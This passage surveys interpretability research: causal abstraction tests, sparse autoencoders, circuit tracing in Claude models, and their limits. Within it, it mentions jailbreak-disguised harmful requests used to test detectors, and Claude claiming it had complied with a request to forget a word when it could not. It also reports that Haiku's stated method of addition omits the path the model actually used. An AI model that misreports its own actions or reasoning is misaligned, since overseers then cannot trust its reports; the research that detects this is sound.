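Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The left side is the result of running the network with the intervention and using the mapping τ to translate the resulting state into the algorithm's variables. The right side is the result of translating the intervention with ω and then running the algorithm with it. The two results must match for every intervention the researcher has chosen to consider. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that this set of interventions limits the strength of the claim.

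The equation also doesn't specify where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore usually require each variable to have a separate group of neurons. Trained networks seldom meet this requirement directly. In an earlier experiment on the pairs task, Geiger and others found no suitable groups of neurons, but the algorithm matched the network once they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer. DAS was designed to find such rotations.

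### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Passing these tests would be stronger evidence for an explanation if no other explanation could pass them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation passes, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler operations in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

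One search looked for circuits first and then interpreted them. It found 85 different circuits in a single network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations that assigned a logical operation to every neuron consistently with its activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. A second search started from the algorithm and looked for places where the network might implement it. It tested only two algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

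Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in a different place in the network as a separate explanation, so these totals do not mean that there are thousands of different algorithms. But the two algorithms they tested both passed perfectly, even though they contradict each other about the intermediate steps.

Larger networks made the problem worse. When the researchers widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm method. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four operations. Nobody can run the same search on a language model, so we don't know whether a model trained on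 many more tasks would have fewer explanations or more.

### When the mapping does the computing

The mapping between network and algorithm can also supply a value that no component of the network computes. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit for the pairs task that computes B₁ and, separately, the final answer in one step, with no component for B₂. But B₂ is true exactly when B₁ equals the answer, so a mapping that can combine those two values recovers B₂. With that mapping, the circuit counts as implementing the two-step algorithm.

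Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
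- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The middle two assumptions explain why the result holds, because they let the mapping perform the computation credited to the network. Since each layer still contains all the information in the input, a complicated enough mapping can compute any intermediate variable from it. Since each output has some activation that produces it, the mapping can also translate a swap into an activation that gives the answer the algorithm requires.

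Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice, even in networks that can't do the task. They trained flexible nonlinear mappings on the Pythia language models, using the name-tracking task and a simple algorithm based on the order of the names. Models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on that task, and a random network reached over 80% on the pairs task. Because the method finds the algorithm even in random networks, it fails the same control as the probes and saliency maps discussed earlier.

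### Ways to narrow the choice

The most common response is to restrict the mapping, usually to rotations and similar linear functions. The theorem then no longer applies, and the results look more sensible. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a flexible mapping fitted almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Linear mappings fitted well only towards the end, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

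But restricting the mapping to linear functions assumes that the network represents its variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable represented nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks provide an example. Linear mappings are not entirely reliable either, since Sutter and colleagues found that these mappings sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself.

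Testing on new inputs can detect mappings that have only memorised their training examples. Wu and colleagues made this point about an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one known answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in general. The new inputs must differ in a relevant way. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings worked on new examples that reused names from training, but failed on names that had not appeared there. Even varied new inputs don't expose every problem. Makelov and colleagues' direction in GPT-2's MLP layer still worked through the dormant route when they tested it on new names, objects and sentence templates.

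Researchers can also accept several explanations and choose between them according to purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If two XOR algorithms pass every test, either is good enough for predicting what a network will answer. But the choice matters to someone who plans to change one of the network's neurons, because that neuron can have a different role in each algorithm.

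## Learned feature dictionaries and what they capture

Probes and alignment searches find only variables that a researcher has already thought of. Reading a model's neurons one by one would avoid this limit, but it looked hopeless in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Some researchers nevertheless argued in 2026 that neurons had been readable all along.

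Bricken and colleagues had hoped to prevent neurons from having several meanings by training models in which very few neurons are active at once. The neurons still had several meanings, even when only one was active at a time. To see why, suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires only in A, the model always predicts the right word in A but has to guess among three words in the other contexts, so its average loss is ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two contexts. Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to change the model and searched its activations for better units than neurons.

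### Superposition in toy networks

The search relied on the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, had tested on tiny networks. Each input was a list x of n numbers, which stood for features. Each number was 0 with probability S and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then restore it:

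h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimised the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

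For example, two features can share one dimension if h = x₁ − x₂ and the network outputs ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2. The network recovers inputs such as (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.5) exactly. It fails only when both features are active, so (0.8, 0.5) comes back as (0.3, 0). If each feature is independently active 10% of the time, both are active only 1% of the time, and the average squared error is about 0.003. If the network instead uses the whole dimension for one feature and always guesses the average for the other, the error is about 0.031, roughly nine times as much.

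The experiments showed that training can produce superposition, but not that language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Some of their networks had features that tended to be active together, but none had features with similar effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues later found clusters of such features in their language model and concluded that the theory was missing an important part of the problem.

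### Training the dictionary

If a model does use superposition, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the task is to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder learns it from examples. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, define the strength of entry i in the dictionary, for an activation x, as

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ),

and rebuild the activation from these strengths as

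x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of entry i. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three entries of length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Let b = 0 and λ = 0.1. The activation (3, 4) equals both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃, so neither version has any error. The penalty is 0.7 for 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 0.5 for 5d₃, so training favours d₃. The encoder weights w have to produce this choice. For entry 1, the weights (1, −0.75) work because they give 3 − 3 = 0 for (3, 4) but still give 1 for (1, 0).

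The penalty also shrinks the strengths. With only d₃ active, the loss is (5 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest at f = 4.95 rather than 5. Templeton and colleagues believed that this shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs. Later designs try to avoid it, for example by keeping a fixed number of the strongest entries instead of penalising strength.

### From 512 neurons to Claude

The two Anthropic papers used nearly the same method at very different scales:

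| | One-layer model (2023) | Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 512 MLP neurons | Residual stream, middle layer |
| Dictionary entries | 512 to 131,072, mostly 4,096 | About 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Raters | One of the researchers, and Claude | Claude 3 Opus |
| Reconstruction | 79% of the MLP layer's benefit to the loss (4,096 entries) | At least 65% of the variance |

In the small model, one entry responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. When the researchers held the entry at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced text that matched their interpretation. They had chosen this entry because it was easy to test, so they also had a rater score a wider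 sample of entries and neurons without knowing which was which. The rater saw examples from the whole range of activation, because the strongest examples alone can make an entry or neuron seem more interpretable than it is. The median score was 12 for the entries and 0 for the neurons, with scores above 8 meaning quite interpretable.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of its entries were for single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. A typical entry from the original model had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in a second model trained from a different random start, compared with 0.46 for neurons. These results are decent evidence that the dictionary picks up something the model learned, at least in a model with one layer.

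Claude 3 Sonnet was a commercial product, and many people had doubted that the method would work on a model of that size. Templeton and colleagues found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they held the entry at ten times its highest natural value, Claude described itself as the bridge. The demonstration became famous, but amplifying the entry that much reveals little about what it does at normal strength.

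An entry for errors in code went through more varied tests. It responds to a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to a misspelled word in an English sentence. Raising it made Claude invent an error message for correct code. Pushing it far below zero made Claude ignore a real bug and give the result the code would have produced without the bug.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether a concept is present when its dictionary entry is active, but did only a basic check of whether the entry is active whenever the concept is present. They thought Claude might have orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding them all with existing methods would take more compute than training Claude had. They also had no rigorous way to tell whether the dictionary captured the model's computation. Entries for deception and power-seeking attracted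 a lot of attention, but the researchers warned against inferring that Claude actually lies. A model trained on many stories about betrayal should be able to represent betrayal. Bricken and colleagues had left open whether models are made of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

In an October 2026 survey of 138 SAE studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that researchers should ask separately whether a dictionary recovers the right features, whether people can interpret them, whether the model computes with them, and whether they are useful. The strongest evidence in the Anthropic papers was that people could interpret the features. There was much less evidence about whether the dictionaries recovered the right ones, and the size of the reconstruction error was already a reason to doubt that they did.

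The usual way of reporting this error makes it look small. Researchers run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations and calculate

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with the activations deleted − original loss).

Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the SAE and to 13 when the researchers delete the residual stream. The SAE then recovers 91% of the loss, but this score is high only because deleting the residual stream does so much damage. A rise from 2 to 3 means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by a factor of 2.7, which makes the language model much worse.

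Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, prefers to ask how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the one with the SAE inserted. He estimated that inserting a state-of-the-art SAE at one layer usually leaves a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result he knew of was a tenth, for OpenAI's 16-million-entry SAE for GPT-4, and *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same figure. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from general scaling trends and many papers don't report enough to do the conversion. Even if it is off by several-fold, much of the model would remain unexplained, and tracing a circuit requires SAEs at many layers at once.

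"Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders" made small changes to the model's weights around an existing SAE. This removed 30% to 55% of the loss that inserting the SAE adds in Google's Gemma models, but the SAE then describes a slightly different model from the one people use.

For steering, researchers can avoid the problem by keeping the part of the activation that the SAE misses. If z is the list of strengths, z′ the edited list and D the matrix of directions, they replace the activation h with

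h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

The change in behaviour then comes only from the edited entries. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this, but note that the edited activation may still be one the model never produces by itself.

### Entries that split and absorb one another

A dictionary might miss part of each activation and still be right about the features it finds. Researchers can check this only on artificial data, where they know the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four modern designs on such data, and three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. That share of variance is slightly higher than the minimum Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude. Artificial data may be harder or easier to decompose than a language model's activations, so the recovery rate in Claude could be quite different, but we can't infer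 it from the explained variance.

Results also depend heavily on settings such as the number of dictionary entries kept active per input. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 true features in which one design recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 entries active, but 23.4% when it kept 50. Nobody knows the right number of active entries for a language model.

In real models, the entries change with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues' 512-entry dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their 4,096-entry dictionary had three, of which one responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They called this feature splitting and conjectured that larger dictionaries show finer detail of the same underlying structure. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* found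 that this is only partly right. Some entries in a larger SAE were new and improved a smaller SAE's reconstruction when added to it, while others resembled entries the smaller SAE already had and made its reconstruction worse.

Absorption is more likely to mislead. In the numerical example above, suppose d₁ means "is a city" and d₂ stands for everything else specific to Paris. Paris is always a city, so the same penalty that keeps the entries few and readable also favors using d₃, which combines the two. The "city" entry then activates on London and Rome but not on Paris. A researcher who looked only at that entry might conclude that the model does not represent Paris as a city, although d₃ contains that information.

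Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* adds that even with no reconstruction error and a fixed level of sparsity, more than one dictionary is generally possible. So it is hard to say what would make one of them the true one. That matters less if the dictionary is a tool for some other purpose, but then it should be possible to show that it works for that purpose.

### A practical test at Google DeepMind

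In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Their data also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on this test, because a classifier that depends on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

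An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on prompts with new disguises. A classifier using one entry from the sparse autoencoder (SAE) couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 entries, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The most informative comparison used a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This probe could use the whole reconstruction rather than a limited number of entries, but it also did significantly worse on the new prompts. The SAE had apparently discarded information that mattered for recognising harmful intent.

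The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and said that the field had probably invested too much in it. They based this decision on more than one experiment. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also from 2025, had tested probes in difficult conditions. SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers warned that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness.

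The DeepMind team also cited a negative result on steering, an expected strength of SAEs, from the 2025 benchmark AxBench. A later benchmark discussed by Lamsiyah and colleagues tested how well a Llama model can be steered to answer in a chosen language. A simple method that adds the difference between the languages' average activations scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on SAE entries. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

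Templeton and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2024. They computed simple directions from the same few examples they had used to find SAE entries, and most of these directions failed to steer Claude as intended. The amount of data may explain the conflict, since Templeton and colleagues had one or a few examples per concept, whereas the DeepMind probes had about 4,000 in total. An SAE takes a lot of compute to train, but it then supplies millions of ready-made directions, which can be useful when labelled examples are scarce.

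### Finding concepts nobody had labelled

The best reply to the negative results is that they come from testing SAEs on the wrong task. To train a probe for harmful intent, a researcher must already know that harmful intent matters and have examples of it. SAEs need no labels, so they can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues are unlikely to have searched for an entry that responds to base64-encoded ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues also found an entry for internal conflict when they asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do. By default Claude claimed to comply, but when they increased the entry's activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

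In the DeepMind study, the SAE entries quickly exposed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and the team cleaned up the data before running the comparison. The cleanup also helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned the same patterns. However, "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" showed that simpler methods can find such patterns too.

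Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, also questioned the logic of the DeepMind test. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, because the test also assumes that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a narrow defeat would have been fine, but such a large gap suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts. The reconstruction result supports this reply because it does not depend on the assumption Marks criticised.

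Another commenter suggested that the model may use a concept of harmful intent that differs slightly from the one in the dataset. A probe trained on the dataset's labels would find the human concept, while an SAE might find the model's own. If so, a fairer test would be to predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse. This is a good proposal, but success on that test wouldn't show that SAEs can detect the harms people care about.

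Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unexpected problems. He expects more from cases where a researcher knows which concept to remove but has no data that isolates it. In earlier work, he and others removed the influence of gender from a classifier that guesses people's professions. They switched off the SAE entries they judged to be about gender, without needing labelled examples of gender. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks acknowledged that this made him less confident that the SAE method would succeed on harder cases.

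Templeton and colleagues argue that a dictionary would have prevented the early work on Othello-GPT from choosing the wrong labels. But they cite a 2024 report whose SAEs found only 9 of 180 board features in that model. A dictionary can therefore reveal something new and may still miss something important.

Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with an ordinary probe when the target is known, and consider SAEs more compelling when researchers want one detailed vocabulary for many questions. That is a much smaller role than SAEs had when they looked like a breakthrough, because they then seemed to offer a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts. Despite the later failures, the 2024 result did make it possible to browse the inside of a commercial model for the first time.

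### Decomposing the weights

An SAE describes the activations that a layer produced, not the operation that produced them. Transcoders go a step further by imitating what a layer computes. Parameter decomposition, which the interpretability company Goodfire pursued in 2026, works on the weights themselves. It splits a weight matrix W into a sum of simple parts,

W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ,

where each part reads one direction vᵢ from its input and writes one direction uᵢ to its output. Many such sums exist, so training looks for one in which each input needs only a few of the parts and the model's output stays the same without the others.

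The 2 × 2 matrix that copies its input unchanged can be split into two parts in more than one way. One split has a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second. Another has a part for the direction (1, 1)/√2 and a part for (1, −1)/√2. In both splits, the parts add up exactly to the matrix. If only one number is active at a time, the split by number needs one part per input, while the diagonal split always needs both. The method would therefore choose the split by number.

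The parts add up to the original weights, so keeping all of them loses nothing, whereas an SAE's reconstruction loses some information. Training also ablates parts, which ties each one more directly to what the network computes. But the choice of parts still depends on the inputs used in training. For example, if the two numbers were always equal, the part for (1, 1)/√2 would be enough on its own, so training would favor the diagonal split.

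## Tracing single answers through production language models

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that links dictionary features into a step-by-step account of how a language model reaches a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features were active and how strongly each one affected later ones.

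### Building an attribution graph

The method relies on transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The feature strengths at layer ℓ and the predicted MLP output are

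aℓ = JumpReLU(Eℓxℓ), ŷℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + … + Dℓ→ℓ aℓ,

where xℓ is the residual stream, the matrices E and D hold the learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training resembles that of an SAE, but the target is the real MLP output. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

To trace one answer, the researchers then go through these steps:

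1. They put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, which gives a replacement model.
2. They record the attention weights that the original model used on this prompt and treat them as constants. They do the same with the rescaling factors between layers.
3. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output. On this prompt, the replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original.
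4. They compute the effect of each feature on each later one. With everything else frozen, a feature's input is a plain sum, in which an earlier feature s contributes its strength times a fixed weight, aₛ · w.
5. They prune the graph, then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. They change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a Texas feature, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.2 from an error term. These make up 60%, 32% and 8% of its input. If a Dallas feature supplies half of the Texas feature's input, the route from Dallas through Texas accounts for 0.5 × 60% = 30% of the "say Austin" feature's input. Pruning adds up such products over every route to the output and keeps the features with the most influence. This typically cuts the number of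 features and other nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

The error terms force the exact match in step 3, so that match is not evidence for the graph. The evidence has to come from step 6, but some of those results are automatic too, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same arithmetic that produced the graph. The informative results are the effects further downstream, especially on the model's answer. In their case studies, Lindsey and colleagues finalized their labels and groups before measuring any of these effects.

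### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, and the graph contains both routes. Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". Some Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features stayed about the same, and Haiku output other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, Haiku output completions that weren't capitals. They then traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they replaced the Texas features in the original run with the California features from the Oakland run, Haiku output "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked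 with other places, although those that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

General disruption to the model could explain why "Austin" disappeared, but it would be unlikely to produce the capital of the substituted state. The swap is therefore good evidence that Haiku represents the state at an intermediate step and that later parts of the model use that representation. It does not measure how much of the normal answer comes from this route and how much from the shortcut.

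### A rhyme chosen in advance

When Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had candidate rhymes before it started the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. They gave it "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines, where features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

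When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" at each token in turn, which changed the final word only when done at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted "like" through features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features led Haiku to build the line differently.

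In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. So Haiku can usually write a line that leads to a word chosen for it. It is less clear how often Haiku chooses such a word by itself, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the others, or Haiku may sometimes write a line without planning its last word. The experiments show that the "rabbit" features help to shape the rest of the line, whether one calls them a plan or an early prediction.

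### Adding 36 and 59

For 36 + 59, the graph splits into parallel paths. An approximate path combines features for numbers near 36 and near 60 into a feature for sums near 92. Another path is exact but covers only the last digit, combining a 6 and a 9 into a sum that ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The step that combines 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Some such step is necessary, because a single feature can't detect a sum directly. Suppose a feature's input is g(a) + h(b), with one part from each number, and the feature is active when this is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then

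g(1) + h(4) + g(2) + h(3) > 0.

The same four terms also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature must be active for at least one of those too, and could not distinguish a sum of 5 from a sum of 4 or 6.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths separately. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the approximate one mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The evidence that the paths are separate is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how either one works.

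The 6-and-9 feature is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku can get the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. Replacing the feature with one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Few of the other results have such a clear test in an unrelated setting.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, but none that corresponded to carrying. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. The graph is incomplete, so the error terms could hide a carrying step, but the approximate path clearly affects the answer and Haiku's explanation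 omits it.

### How much the graphs leave out

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The examples they published are successes, which they call a biased sample shaped by what their tools can detect. The researchers also chose the prompts, so the one-quarter figure doesn't measure how much of Haiku's behavior the method can explain.

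Without the error terms and frozen attention, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it excluded the easiest cases. Haiku's transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's, so Haiku's replacement may well match the original less often.

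Ameisen and colleagues checked whether influence in the graph predicts what happens in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. When they made the same change in both the original and the replacement model, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but diverged quickly over further layers. In the case studies, they typically tried several layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect. This evidence supports the main routes in a graph much more than its individual connections.

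Sometimes the error terms hide the computation of interest. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, the model refused, but they could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Feature splitting also means that two graphs can contain different features even when the model does the same thing on both prompts. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

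Lindsey and colleagues caution that if their method failed to find a dangerous mechanism, that would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because there is a significant chance that they had missed it.

### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing attention removes part of the explanation. In a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph traced this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but did not show why Haiku attended to that word. Researchers had explained this kind of attention in much smaller models in 2021, when they found induction heads. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War showed Haiku copying the letter B from the list of options, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year.

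Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this step. A head's attention score, before the scores of all positions compete, is the product xᵀWy, where x is the residual stream at the current position, y is the one at the position it might attend to, and W is a matrix of weights. If an SAE describes x and y as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features,

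Σ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ),

plus terms for errors and constants. Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the strengths of the two features, and uᵢ and vⱼ are their directions. The largest terms show which pairs drew the head's attention.

In the Aunt Sally text, Haiku partly matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle, so it was matching a kind of name as well as a repeated word. When the researchers removed this feature from what the relevant heads read at "Sally", Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a feature for correct answers. Suppressing this feature at 1945 and adding it to another option shifted Haiku's choice.

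These results filled two of the gaps acknowledged in the first papers. The extended method still doesn't automatically explain why a head ignored the other positions, and its account of the MLP layers may hold only for inputs very close to the one traced. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) proposes another way to break down attention scores, but still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

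### From one prompt to a general mechanism

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for open models. By August, users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs. That month, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others from five organisations published a review, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. It reports that several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings, though mostly on small models with less interesting behaviour. Goodfire applied the method to how GPT-2 compares numbers and recovered much of the known structure, with hints that the transcoder divides the computation differently from earlier accounts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through ordinary MLP neurons, so the method doesn't depend on transcoders.

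These replications show that the tools work outside Anthropic. But each graph covers a single prompt, so it isn't a general account of the model. The joint review compares graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one input. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Likewise, the Dallas graph doesn't explain how Haiku stores facts about geography.

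Addition also shows how the choice of method can affect the description. Other researchers found that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, much like the Clock algorithm in small networks. Attribution graphs for the same task show table entries instead. The joint review attributes this to transcoders, which can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate features because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. Both descriptions may be correct, but someone who saw only the graphs would probably not guess that there was a helix.

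A graph backed by interventions can show that an intermediate step affects the answer to one prompt. To support a broader claim about the model, researchers need to test many prompts, chosen to vary the quantity that the supposed mechanism computes.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

The most thorough study of this kind, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), used a graph only as a starting point for studying how Haiku predicts line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict where a line will break, a model has to compare the space left with the length of the next word, but its input contains no character counts, only tokens. The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks well at every width.

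The researchers first tried probes and patching but made almost no progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. An attribution graph for one prompt then revealed separate features for the number of characters in the current line and the width of the previous line. Ten features together represent the current count, each active over an overlapping range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65.

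The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a curve that twists through six dimensions. A linear probe could predict the count almost perfectly (R² of 0.985), even though Haiku doesn't store it along a single direction. Unlike a straight line, the curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without very large activations and lets an attention head compare two counts by rotation.

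A circle is enough to show how this comparison works. Put a count of i characters at an angle of 2i degrees and a width of k characters at 2k degrees. If a head rotates the counts forward by another 10 degrees, its score is

cos(2° × (k − i − 5)),

which is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. Multiplying two positions on a straight line would give a number that just keeps growing, with no peak to mark the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that rotate the curve in this way. One head alone can't tell which side of its peak it is on, and in Haiku the output of one of them is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different offsets resolve the ambiguity.

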